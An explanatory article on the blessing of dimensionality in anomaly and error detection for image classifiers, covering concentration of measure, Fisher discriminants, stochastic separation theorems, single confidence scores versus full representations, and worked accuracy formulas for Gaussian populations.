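# The blessing of dimensionality in anomaly and error detection: when high-dimensional representations separate inputs that a single score cannot

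## The claim and the terms it uses

The blessing of dimensionality refers to a group of effects that make some problems in data analysis easier when each data item has many coordinates. A neural network turns each input into a long vector of numbers, and most detectors of bad inputs reduce that vector to one number. In error and anomaly detection, the blessing of dimensionality is the narrower claim that a simple boundary in the full vector space can often separate inputs that the single number does not.

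An image classifier trained on a thousand kinds of everyday object and animal labels a sharp photograph of a cat "cat" with a confidence of 0.97. It labels a blurred photograph of another cat "fox" with a confidence of 0.55. It then labels a chest X-ray, for which it has no class, "radiator", also with a confidence of 0.55. These numbers are invented, but the situation is ordinary. Someone who sees only the confidence can tell that the last two labels are doubtful, but not that they are wrong for different reasons. A sharper photograph would probably fix the cat's label but would not help with the X-ray. Some sharp, correctly labelled cats will also come out at 0.55, and a check that uses only the confidence cannot flag the two errors without flagging those cats too.

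Before it produced the confidence, however, the network computed a vector of perhaps 2,048 numbers for each image. Images of blurred cats and X-rays can have the same confidence but lie in quite different parts of that 2,048-dimensional space. If they do, a detector that uses the whole vector can tell them apart. Whether they do depends on the particular network and inputs, and can't be determined from geometry alone.

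### Populations, representations and scores

A population here means all inputs of one kind, treated as draws from one probability distribution. The example has three populations: correctly labelled inputs; misclassifications, which come from the training distribution but get the wrong label; and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a source the network was not trained on. The representation of an input is the vector the network computes for it at some layer, so each population becomes a cloud of points. If the vector had only two coordinates, we could draw the clouds on paper, perhaps with the correct inputs around the origin, the blurred cats to the east and the X-rays equally far to the north.

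A score is a single number computed from an input or its representation and compared with a threshold. Confidence and distance from the centre of the correct cloud are both scores. In the drawing, that distance is the same at every point on a circle around the origin, so the eastern and northern clouds get the same scores despite the wide gap between them.

The usual measure of how well a score works is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal input. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In the drawing, distance from the origin could have an AUROC near 1 for separating correct inputs from everything else, but only 0.5 for separating blurred cats from X-rays. An AUROC therefore describes how a score performs on a particular pair of populations, and a high value for one pair doesn't guarantee a high value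 for another.

### Hyperplanes and the Fisher discriminant

Two sets of points are linearly separable if a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) can be placed with one set on each side. This means there is a direction $w$ and a threshold $t$ such that $w \cdot x > t$ for every $x$ in one set and $w \cdot x < t$ for every $x$ in the other. Since $w \cdot x$ is a single number, a linear detector also produces a score. Unlike with confidence, the builder chooses the direction $w$ to suit the two populations being separated, and can choose a different one for another pair.

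The Fisher discriminant picks it by formula. With $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ for the means of the two populations and $\Sigma$ for their covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how far they vary together, the direction is

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

A small example shows the effect of $\Sigma^{-1}$. Suppose that in both clouds each coordinate has variance 1 and the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8, so the clouds are ellipses stretched along the rising diagonal. The error cloud sits one unit to the right of the correct cloud, at the same height. The formula then gives $w = (2.78, -2.22)$. The second coordinate has the same average in both populations and is useless by itself, yet it gets a weight almost as large in magnitude as the first, because subtracting it cancels much of their shared variation. If the clouds are Gaussian, the AUROC rises from 0.76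 with the first coordinate alone to 0.88 with both.

The same thing is easier to see after whitening, a linear change of coordinates that moves the mean to the origin, turns the axes towards the directions in which the data vary, and rescales each axis to variance 1. This turns a tilted ellipse into a circle. After whitening with $\Sigma$, the Fisher direction is the straight line from one mean to the other. In practice, Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, discard the directions in which the data hardly vary before rescaling, since dividing by a tiny spread would inflate noise. They prefer Fisher's rule to other ways of finding a hyperplane because it needs no iterative search. It takes one matrix inversion after estimating the covariance, and the work of that estimate grows in proportion to the number of data points. A support vector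 machine, which searches for the hyperplane with the widest margin, can need a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of points.

### Curse, blessing and concentration of measure

The older term is "curse of dimensionality", which Richard Bellman, a mathematician who worked on optimisation, introduced in 1957 for the difficulty of searching a space with many variables. Donoho (2000), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis*, repeats his calculation that a grid with a spacing of one tenth has 10<sup>10</sup> points in a ten-dimensional unit cube and 10<sup>20</sup> in a twenty-dimensional one. As dimensions are added, any method that has to fill the space with examples soon has too few.

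The opposite phrase, "blessing of dimensionality," dates from the late 1990s. *Blessing of dimensionality* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2018) reports that Paul Kainen described several cases in 1997 where high dimension made computation easier, and that he suspected a geometric cause. Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, discussed both the curse and the blessings in a lecture in August 2000. The first blessing he listed was concentration of measure, the tendency of lengths, angles and other smooth functions of high-dimensional random vectors to lie close to their typical values.

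One of his examples is the length of a vector whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussian numbers. In the plane, such a vector has an average length of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.66, so short and long vectors are both common. With 1,000 coordinates, the average length is about 31.6 but the standard deviation is still only about 0.7, so nearly all the vectors end in a thin shell. In their textbook *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) illustrate this with an orange. A peel one hundredth of the radius thick holds 3% of the volume of an ordinary orange, but more than 99.99% of the volume of a 1,000-dimensional one.

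The general result goes back to the French mathematician Paul Lévy. Let $x$ be a random point on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions, and let $f$ be any function that never changes by more than the distance moved. If $M$ is the median of $f$, then, in the form that Gorban and Tyukin give,

$$P(|f(x) - M| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2\exp(-n\varepsilon^2/2).$$

For a deviation of 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.9 in ten dimensions, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. In 1,000 dimensions, it is 0.013.

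Both the curse and the blessing follow from this. If we draw many points from the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian cloud, any two lie almost at right angles as seen from the centre, so the distance between them is about 44.7, with a standard deviation of about 1. Because all the points are roughly the same distance from one another, finding an input's nearest neighbour loses most of its meaning. But each point is also easy to separate from the rest. A chosen point lies about 31.6 units from the centre. Along the direction from the centre to that point, the positions of the others follow a standard Gaussian, so the furthest of a billion lies only about 6 units out. A hyperplane perpendicular to that direction, placed anywhere in the gap, separates the chosen point from the whole billion. In two dimensions this would almost never work, because a typical point lies only 1.25 units out and many others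 lie further along the same direction. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) also treats the concentration of distances both as an obstacle to measuring the decision boundaries of networks and as a simplification that a well-chosen method can exploit.

Concentration can also make errors harder to detect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that it can place even a very small set of misclassified inputs close to many correctly classified ones. This is one proposed explanation for adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to make the network err. The same work cautions that real images do not spread evenly over a sphere and may lie near a structured surface of much lower dimension. That caution also applies to the blessing of dimensionality. All these calculations depend on the effective dimension, the number of directions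 in which the data vary, which can be far below the length of the vector.

### From extreme points to errors

The convex hull of a set of points in the plane is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. A point is a corner of the hull exactly when a straight line can separate it from all the others. Corners are rare in low dimensions. Donoho and Tanner's *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* cites the classical result that, in a fixed dimension, the number of corners of a Gaussian cloud grows only like a power of the logarithm of the number of points. In the plane that power is one half, so nearly all the points of a large cloud lie inside the hull.

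Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, describe how, when the dimension is a fixed fraction of the number of points and both are large, all the points lie on the boundary of their convex hull. Even the line between a typical pair of points runs along the boundary. The theory assumed Gaussian data, but in millions of computer trials they found closely matching thresholds for a range of other distributions. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2020), in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, point out that Bárány and Füredi had earlier proved similar results for points spread evenly in a ball.

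Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016) applied the geometry to AI errors in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*. They wanted to correct mistakes in finished systems that are expensive or impossible to retrain. If the internal vector behind a mistake is an extreme point, a small linear classifier, called a corrector, can flag it without changing the system's other decisions. The group added to the geometry by showing that the Fisher discriminant gives a separating hyperplane with high probability, so there is no need to search for one. *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026) studies these theorems for the vectors that large foundation models produce, and presents the blessing as a benefit of requiring error bounds to hold only with high probability.

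### Separating points, samples and populations

Researchers use the word "separable" for three different things, and a result about one of them can easily pass for a result about another.

Separating a point means finding a hyperplane with that point on one side and a large set of other points on the other. Gorban and colleagues' 2016 theorem covers this kind of separation. For points spread evenly in a 50-dimensional ball, they calculate that a hyperplane can separate a random point from a billion others with a probability of about 0.996. They also show that the probability that every point in a sample of 1,000 is separable from the other 999 exceeds 0.985. However, the chosen point in the theorem comes from the same distribution as all the others, and nothing about it is erroneous or unusual. The theorem would hold equally for a correct input picked at random and an error that had nothing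 in common with any other error.

Separating a sample means finding a hyperplane that divides a finite set of labelled points by label without a mistake. In the plane, a line can separate any three points that do not all lie on one line, whatever their labels. No line can separate the four corners of a square if opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners do not. Gorban and Tyukin state the general rule that a hyperplane in $n$ dimensions can separate up to $n+1$ points in general position, however they are labelled. General position means that no three points lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) sets out Cover's 1965 theorem, which extends the count to larger samples. A team with 700 labelled examples and a 2,048-dimensional representation should therefore expect a perfect split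 even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

Bandeira and colleagues illustrate the danger with five pictures of cars and five of bicycles. One feature, such as the number of red pixels, will probably not separate the cars from the bicycles, but adding more features eventually will. By the rule above, nine features are always enough for ten pictures in general position, even if the features are irrelevant to the difference between a car and a bicycle. The resulting classifier may fail badly on an eleventh picture.

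Separating two populations means finding a rule that keeps working on new inputs. No hyperplane can perfectly separate two Gaussian clouds, because they overlap everywhere, if only in their far tails. A hyperplane with direction $w$ and threshold $t$ therefore only has to separate them with high probability, so that a new normal input rarely satisfies $w \cdot x > t$ and a new error usually does. The detector flags inputs that satisfy this inequality, and its false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags.

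A detector needs this last kind of separation, and neither of the others implies it. Suppose errors and normal inputs had the same distribution, a 2,048-dimensional Gaussian. A hyperplane could almost certainly separate any single error from a billion normal inputs, and another could perfectly split any labelled sample of up to 2,049 points. But every detector would have an AUROC of 0.5 on new inputs.

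Gorban and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their 2018 paper on linear discriminants, which lists the separation of whole sets of points as a further problem, important for applications but outside the paper's scope. The 2020 review by Gorban and colleagues adds that a corrector built for one mistake often prevents some new ones as well, because mistakes tend to be correlated. That is a reasonable hope for many systems, but it depends on new errors falling near old ones, which no number of dimensions can guarantee. Extra dimensions help a detector for new inputs only if the populations differ along some of them.

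## Deciding whether a single score is enough

A detector can reduce a representation to one number without losing accuracy if the distributions of normal inputs and anomalies are completely known. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best possible test between two known distributions uses a single number, the likelihood ratio. If normal inputs have probability density $p_0$ and anomalies have density $p_1$, the ratio at an input $x$ is $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$. Among tests with the same rate of false alarms, the one that flags the inputs with the highest ratios misses the fewest anomalies (Heng and Soh, 2025, *Know When to Abstain*).

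Suppose one detector flags every input with a ratio of at least $t$, and a rival flags a different region with the same false positive rate. Inputs that both flag don't affect the comparison. Since the false positive rates are equal, the inputs that only the ratio detector flags and those that only the rival flags make up the same share $q$ of the normal population. The first group has ratios of at least $t$, so it includes at least a share $tq$ of the anomalies. The second group has ratios below $t$, so it includes at most $tq$, and the rival can't catch more anomalies than the ratio detector.

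Only the order of the inputs matters, so any score that ranks them as the ratio does is equally good. For two Gaussian clouds with a common covariance matrix, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = w\cdot x - c,$$

where $w$ is the Fisher direction and $c$ is a constant. The AUROC of 0.88 that the Fisher discriminant reached on the tilted ellipses was therefore the most that any detector, linear or not, could have achieved. The length of the vector makes no difference to this result. *Defining metrics of visual acuity from theoretical models of observers* applies it to whole images. If the noise is Gaussian, independent and identically distributed, the ideal test between two known images multiplies the data by the difference of the two and adds up the products.

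Even the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability a network gives to its chosen label, can be an optimal score for separating correct predictions from wrong ones. Heng and Soh apply the lemma to this case. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a label is right equal the likelihood ratio of correct to wrong predictions times a constant. If the MSP at each input equals the true probability that the label is right, it therefore ranks inputs exactly as the ratio does. This condition is demanding, and networks often fail even the weaker one that 90% of all labels given with a confidence of 0.9 are correct.

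Reducing a vector to one number does no harm in itself. Single scores fail because someone chose the score before knowing what the anomaly would look like, or because there are more than two populations to tell apart.

### Choosing a score before the anomaly is known

The likelihood ratio depends on $p_1$, which a builder who has never seen the anomaly doesn't know. Suppose normal inputs form a round Gaussian cloud in the plane, centred at the origin with variance 1 in each direction. If the anomalies form a cloud of the same shape around $(3,0)$, the best score is the first coordinate, with an AUROC of 0.98. The same score has an AUROC of 0.5 for anomalies around $(0,3)$ and 0.02 for anomalies around $(-3,0)$, so no single score is best for all three.

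*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) compares the MSP with a consistency score on real networks. The consistency score runs the network again on six mildly altered copies of an image, using changes such as rotation, blur and compression, and measures how stable the label and its confidence are. On clean images, the MSP was better at finding misclassifications in every family of models. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, the gap in AUROC was 0.057, and the consistency score needed 8 to 15 times the computation. Kalita and Singh then made adversarial inputs with changes of at most 2/255 of the brightness range. The consistency score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the MSP. The MSP's AUROC was below 0.5 because the attacked images tended to have higher confidence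 than the clean ones.

Kalita and Singh also explain why the extra score added so little on clean images. A network's logits are the raw class values it converts into probabilities, and the margin is the gap between the two largest. They prove that an alteration can change the label only if the margin is at most $\sqrt2$ times the distance the alteration moves the logits. The margin was already available from the clean image, and among images with similar margins, that distance predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515. Anyone considering a second score can run the same check by holding the existing score roughly constant and seeing whether the new one still separates anything.

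Collecting more normal data does not remove the difficulty. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, study detectors that must reject both misclassifications and OOD inputs. They prove that no method trained only on normal data, however much it gets, can guarantee a nearly optimal detector for every possible pair of normal and OOD distributions. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every pair, so a score may still work well on the anomalies that a particular system meets. The theorem also does not apply if the system's builder assumes something about the anomalies, such as that they lie far from the training data, but the builder then has to justify that assumption.

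### More than two populations

Now suppose that there are $K$ kinds of anomaly, with densities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, besides the normal population. TU Berlin's *The M-ary Decision Problem* describes the essential object in such a problem as a vector of likelihoods, one for each hypothesis. Dividing each by the normal density leaves $K$ ratios, $r_j(x)=p_j(x)/p_0(x)$. If $\pi_j$ is the share of population $j$ among all inputs, Bayes' rule gives

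$$P(\text{population } j \mid x)=\frac{\pi_j\,r_j(x)}{\pi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\pi_i\,r_i(x)}.$$

The input enters this formula only through the $K$ ratios, so they are enough to find the decision with the lowest expected cost, whatever the costs are. In general we can't drop any of them, because two inputs may agree on every ratio but one and still need different decisions. *Ideal Observers and Optimal ROC Hypersurfaces in N-Class Classification* (Edwards, Metz and Kupinski, 2004) starts from the two-class result, where deciding by a single ratio maximises expected utility, and takes up this general case.

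For Gaussian populations with a common covariance, the logarithm of each ratio is again linear, $w_j\cdot x-c_j$, where $w_j$ is the Fisher direction for normal inputs and population $j$. A vector of 2,048 numbers then reduces to $K$ linear projections with no loss. If all the means lie on one line, a single projection determines every ratio.

A single score chosen to detect known kinds of anomaly can miss a new kind. Suppose each kind of input forms a round cloud of variance 1 in the plane. Normal inputs are centered on $(0,0)$, ambiguous inputs, which fall between two known classes, on $(3,0)$, and novel inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data, on $(0,3)$. A builder who knows about these might well choose $x+y$ as the score, since both kinds of anomaly raise it by 3 on average. But if a third kind of anomaly then appears around $(3,-3)$, its average score is 0, the same as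 for normal inputs. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of populations, counting whichever of the two tends to score higher as the anomaly.

| Pair of populations | $x+y$ | $x-y$ | Best projection for that pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and ambiguous | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Normal and novel | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Normal and third anomaly | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Ambiguous and novel | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
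| Ambiguous and third anomaly | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Novel and third anomaly | 0.93 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

When the score is $x+y$, ambiguous and novel inputs have exactly the same distribution of scores. The third anomaly has the same score distribution as normal inputs, so the detector flags both equally often at any threshold.

The column for $x-y$ shows that a single score's failures can't be attributed to the number of dimensions alone. A builder who knew all four centres could choose this score, which puts novel inputs around $-3$, normal ones around 0, ambiguous ones around 3 and the third anomaly around 6. Thresholds halfway between those centres would sort all four populations fairly well. However, this rule recognises only 71% of normal inputs as normal, while assigning each point to the nearest centre in the plane recognises 86%. The three log ratios, $3x-4.5$, $3y-4.5$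 and $3x-3y-9$, together determine both coordinates, and no single projection preserves both.

In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure two quantities much like the axes of this example. Their ambiguity score is the estimated probability of the strongest competing class divided by that of the predicted class. Their atypicality score is one divided by the density of the predicted class's training data at the input. They plotted both scores on a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. The ambiguity score was low far from the boundary between the classes, even where there was no training data. The atypicality score was too low for errors close to the boundary.

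If every kind of anomaly gets the same response, the final decision needs only one number again, but it takes several numbers to compute it. Franc and colleagues derive the optimal rule for rejecting misclassifications and OOD inputs together. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the network's label is wrong and $g(x)$ the ratio of the OOD density to the normal density. The detector should reject an input when

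$$s(x)=r(x)+\frac{\alpha\rho}{1-\alpha}\,g(x)$$

exceeds a threshold, where $\rho$ is the smallest share of normal inputs that it must accept and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on letting OOD inputs through.

In an invented example with $\rho=0.9$, one input has $r=0.45$ and $g=0.1$, and another has $r=0.05$ and $g=0.6$. At $\alpha=0.5$ their scores are 0.54 and 0.59, so the second, the probable OOD input, is more suspicious. At $\alpha=0.2$ the scores are 0.47 and 0.19, and the order reverses. A single score stored before the costs are agreed can't rank the inputs correctly in both cases. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the same two quantities from separate costs for rejecting a normal input and accepting an OOD one. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022)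 had already combined two scores with a hand-made formula, which Franc and colleagues show is not optimal when both quantities are exact.

### What the common scores discard

Most ready-made scores come from the last steps of the network. Write $h$ for the representation just before the output layer and $z=Wh+b$ for the logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities $p_j=e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Four common scores are then

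$$\text{MSP}=\max_j p_j,\qquad H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad E=-\log\sum_j e^{z_j},\qquad \lVert h\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes. $E$ is the energy, which is low when at least one logit is large. $\lVert h\rVert$ is the feature norm, the length of the representation. A low MSP, a high entropy or a high energy usually counts as a sign of an anomaly.

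The MSP ignores how the network distributes the remaining probability. The outputs $(0.5,0.5,0)$ and $(0.5,0.25,0.25)$ have the same MSP, although their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. Neither the MSP nor the entropy depends on which classes receive the probability, so an even split between cat and fox gets the same scores as one between cat and radiator. Both also ignore the overall level of the logits, since logits of $(2,1,0)$ and $(12,11,10)$ produce identical probabilities.

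Energy differs for those two, at $-2.4$ and $-12.4$, because it depends on the overall level of the logits. But it can be the same whether the classes are tied or one is far ahead. With two classes, logits of $(5,5)$ and $(5.69,0)$ both have an energy of about $-5.69$, while the MSP is 0.5 for the first and 0.997 for the second.

Temperature scaling, a routine adjustment that divides all the logits by one constant to improve calibration, can even change the order in which the MSP ranks inputs. The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only when there are two classes, although Kalita and Singh state that scaling leaves it unchanged. For example, logits of $(12,8,-40)$ and $(12,6.8,6.8)$ give MSPs of 0.982 and 0.989, but dividing the logits by 4 reverses the order, giving 0.73 and 0.65. Heng and Soh prefer the margin partly because the division does not change its ranking.

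A larger problem is that no score computed from the logits can detect a change in $h$ that leaves the logits the same. In a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the matrix $W$ has 1,000 rows, so $h$ can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. If an X-ray differs from a blurred cat only along those directions, a linear projection of $h$ can separate them, but no function of the output can. This is perhaps the clearest reason to use the representation itself.

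The feature norm uses the whole representation but discards its direction, like the distance from the origin in the drawing of cats and X-rays.

### Magnitude against direction

Gillis and Spadon (2026) show in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* how much the choice between length and direction can matter. They mainly study last-layer ensembles, which are sets of linear units that share the features of one frozen network. One type of unit is trained without class labels to keep its output as close to zero as possible on normal data, while a penalty keeps the units' directions at right angles to one another. A large output then suggests an anomaly. The usual score is the magnitude $S_N=\lVert C^{\top}h\rVert$, where the columns of $C$ are the units' directions.

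$S_N$ can be large because $h$ points away from the normal data or merely because $h$ is long. In a two-dimensional example, normal data lie along the first axis, and a single unit reads off the second coordinate. A normal point at $(10,0.5)$ scores 0.5 and an anomaly at $(0.3,0.3)$ scores 0.3, so the normal point ranks as more anomalous. Dividing $S_N$ by the length of $h$ gives a direction score, $S_D=S_N/\lVert h\rVert$, which is the sine of the angle between $h$ and the normal data. The normal point now scores 0.05 and the anomaly 0.71.

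Gillis and Spadon compared the two scores on four image networks, with ten random seeds each. They trained the first two networks in the table on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The other five classes were the near anomalies, and photographs of house numbers were the far ones. The other two networks were trained on all ten classes, with other photograph collections as near anomalies and house numbers as far ones. For ResNet-18, the far anomalies also included handwritten digits and textures. The table shows mean AUROCs.

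| Network | Near, magnitude | Near, direction | Far, magnitude | Far, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFARNet | 0.446 | 0.624 | 0.218 | 0.511 |
| WRN-10-4 | 0.529 | 0.689 | 0.794 | 0.300 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.605 | 0.778 | 0.677 | 0.872 |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.581 | 0.746 | 0.806 | 0.922 |

Direction does better in seven of the eight comparisons, and on near anomalies it raises the AUROC by 0.16 to 0.18 for every network. The exception is WRN-10-4, where the house numbers stood out by their magnitude and dividing it out lowered the AUROC from 0.794 to 0.300. Combining the two by taking the larger of the standardised scores gave an AUROC of 0.389 for far anomalies on CIFARNet, although the paper says this combination never falls below chance (0.5).

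The repaired score doesn't beat simpler ones either. In a separate comparison on ResNet-18, the direction score reached 0.807 for near anomalies and 0.906 for far ones, below the MSP (0.859 and 0.909), energy (0.853 and 0.915) and distance to neighbouring training images (0.887 and 0.934). Gillis and Spadon report that the same units held information that the magnitude score had discarded, but they don't claim to have the best detector.

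Another of their experiments shows how a score can be informative and still fail. Using a handwritten-digit network with 128 features, they raised the number of units to 128. That many directions at right angles span the whole feature space, so $S_N$ becomes the length of the entire feature vector. The AUROC fell to 0.139 for unfamiliar digits and 0.044 for pictures of clothing. Reversing the sign would turn 0.044 into 0.956, but a builder with no examples of the anomaly could not know that the sign was wrong.

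### How many scores to keep

The number of scores a detector needs depends first on which populations it must tell apart. Brown (2011), in lecture slides on hypothesis testing, uses a coin to show that the number of hypotheses depends on the question. Deciding which of several known biases the coin has means choosing among many hypotheses, but deciding only whether it is fair means choosing between two, even if an unfair coin could have any of those biases. Similarly, identifying what is wrong with an input requires a different detector from checking whether anything is wrong.

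The builder should therefore write down the response each population calls for and merge populations that share a response. If blurred cats and X-rays both go to the same human reviewer, and mistakes on either are equally serious, one score is enough. That score should be the likelihood ratio for a mixture of the two in the proportions expected in use. If those proportions are likely to change, storing the separate ratios and combining them later is safer. If a blurred cat should prompt a request for a sharper photograph while an X-ray should get no label, the detector needs two ratios.

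Whether a builder can estimate those ratios depends on the available examples. With labelled examples of each population, the builder can estimate them directly, as Heng and Soh do from training inputs that the network got right and wrong. Unlabelled records from a working system can also help. Franc and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish such records from known normal inputs. If a share $\pi$ of the records is OOD, the density ratio between records and normal data is $\pi g(x)+1-\pi$. This rises with $g(x)$, so it ranks inputs in the same order as $g(x)$ without any labelled anomalies. To add $g(x)$ to the risk of a wrong label, the builder also needs its scale, which requires an estimate of $\pi$.

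Without examples of anomalies, choosing a score means guessing how they will differ from normal inputs. It then makes sense to run a few scores that miss different kinds of anomalies, such as the MSP and a distance in the representation, each with its own threshold. False alarms limit the number of scores, because two that each flag 1% of normal inputs can together flag up to 2%, and ten can flag up to 10%.

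## Calculating how separation between two populations changes with dimension

How much a detector gains from extra coordinates depends only on the distance between the two populations, measured in units of their spread. For Gaussian populations, an exact formula gives the best possible accuracy from that distance. Weak evidence in many coordinates can add up to near-perfect separation, but in three common situations it doesn't.

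### The accuracy formula

Suppose normal inputs and errors both form round Gaussian clouds with variance 1 in every direction, and the means are a distance $D$ apart. The likelihood ratio then depends only on an input's position along the line through the two means. On that line, normal inputs follow a standard Gaussian centred at 0 and errors follow the same curve centred at $D$. If the two kinds are equally common and mistakes on either are equally serious, the best threshold is halfway, at $D/2$. An input ends up on the wrong side only if it lies more than $D/2$ from its own mean in the direction of the other, so

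$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi(D/2),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $z$.

By Pythagoras, $D^2$ is the sum of the squared shifts in the separate coordinates. If each of $n$ coordinates shifts by 0.2, then $D=0.2\sqrt n$. Accuracy is 54% with one coordinate, 84% with 100, and 98% with 400. The best rule in this case adds up the coordinates. The average total for errors is $0.2n$ higher than for normal inputs, while the standard deviation of the total is only $\sqrt n$.

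Errors are usually rare, so the share of them that a detector catches at a fixed false positive rate is often more informative than its accuracy. A threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, and the detector then catches a share $\Phi(D-2.33)$ of the errors. That share is 2% with one coordinate, 37% with 100 and 95% with 400. A detector with 84% accuracy can therefore miss most errors when its false positive rate is held at 1%.

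If the coordinates are correlated or have unequal variances, but both populations share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whitening restores the round clouds. The formula still holds with

$$D^2=(\mu_1-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

This $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the means. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) gives the best error rate in this general form. Adding coordinates lowers that error rate only to the extent that it increases $D$.

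### When only some coordinates shift

Suppose that 25 independent coordinates shift by 0.2 and the others have the same distribution in both populations. Then $D=1$ and the best accuracy is 69%, whether the vector has 25 coordinates or 2,500.

Two populations can remain poorly separated even when every coordinate shifts, if the shifts shrink too fast. If the first coordinate shifts by 0.2, the second by 0.1, the third by 0.067 and so on, the sum of the squared shifts never exceeds 0.066. Accuracy stays at about 55% however many coordinates are added.

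### When the coordinates are correlated

Now let every coordinate shift by 0.2 again, but give every pair a correlation of 0.1. Each coordinate then behaves like the sum of private noise, with variance 0.9, and a common disturbance, with variance 0.1, that affects all of them together. Averaging many coordinates removes the private noise but leaves the common part. Working out $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives

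$$D^2=\frac{0.04\,n}{1+0.1(n-1)},$$

which can never exceed $0.04/0.1=0.4$. Accuracy is 62% with 100 coordinates and still 62% with a million.

Whether correlation reduces separation depends on the direction of the shift. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, use the same matrix as an example and list its eigenvalues, which are the variances along its principal axes. With correlation $\rho$, the variance is $1+(n-1)\rho$ along the direction in which all coordinates rise together and $1-\rho$ in every direction perpendicular to it. A shift that raises half the coordinates by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2 lies entirely in the lower-variance directions. For that shift, $\rho=0.1$ gives $D^2=0.04n/0.9$, and 100 coordinates give 85%, slightly better than the 84% without correlation.

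As the tilted ellipses showed, correlation can make a coordinate useful even if it does not shift. *Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA* (2013) points out that equal correlation helps when only a few of many features differ between the classes. With 25 shifted coordinates alone, a correlation of 0.1 cuts the best accuracy from 69% to 61%. Adding 975 unshifted coordinates with the same correlation raises it to 70%, because the Fisher discriminant can estimate the common disturbance from them and subtract it.

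A detector that ignores correlation loses this benefit. The independence rule, also called naive Bayes, treats the coordinates as unrelated and weights each one by its shift divided by its variance. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, it gets 61%, compared with 70% for the Fisher discriminant. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) shows that, for coordinates scaled to variance 1, the two rules do equally well only when the difference of the means lies along a principal axis of the correlation matrix. In one of its examples, the independence rule misclassifies 30.9% of inputs and the Fisher discriminant 6.7%.

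### When the means come from a small sample

So far the detector's builder has known the means exactly. In practice the builder averages $m$ examples of each kind, and each coordinate of the estimated difference then carries an error with variance $2/m$. Over $n$ coordinates these errors add about $2n/m$ to the squared length of the estimated difference, so its length is about $\sqrt{D^2+2n/m}$ instead of $D$. The added length points in a random direction and contributes nothing to separation. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is about $D/\sqrt{D^2+2n/m}$, and multiplying $D/2$ by it gives

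$$\text{accuracy}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{D^2}{2\sqrt{D^2+2n/m}}\right).$$

Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, prove this as a limit for large samples, in a form that also covers unequal class sizes. For a separation of $D=2$ in $n=1000$ dimensions, accuracy would be 84% if the class means were known. When the means are estimated from 20 examples per class, the estimated direction is about 79 degrees from the true one and accuracy is 58%. With 1,000 examples per class, accuracy rises to 79%.

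The table applies the formulas to shifts of 0.2. The last two columns assume independent coordinates and means estimated from 20 examples per class.

| Coordinates | All shift | Only 25 shift | All shift, correlation 0.1 | All shift, estimated means | Only 25 shift, estimated means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69% | 69% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 100 | 84% | 69% | 62% | 70% | 56% |
| 400 | 98% | 69% | 62% | 86% | 53% |
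| 1,600 | over 99.9% | 69% | 62% | 98% | 52% |

If all the coordinates shift, estimation only slows the gain, because $D^2$ grows as fast as the noise term. If only 25 shift, every further coordinate makes the detector worse. In general, $D^2$ has to be large compared with $\sqrt{n/m}$. When errors are scarce, this condition is much stricter than requiring a large $D$.

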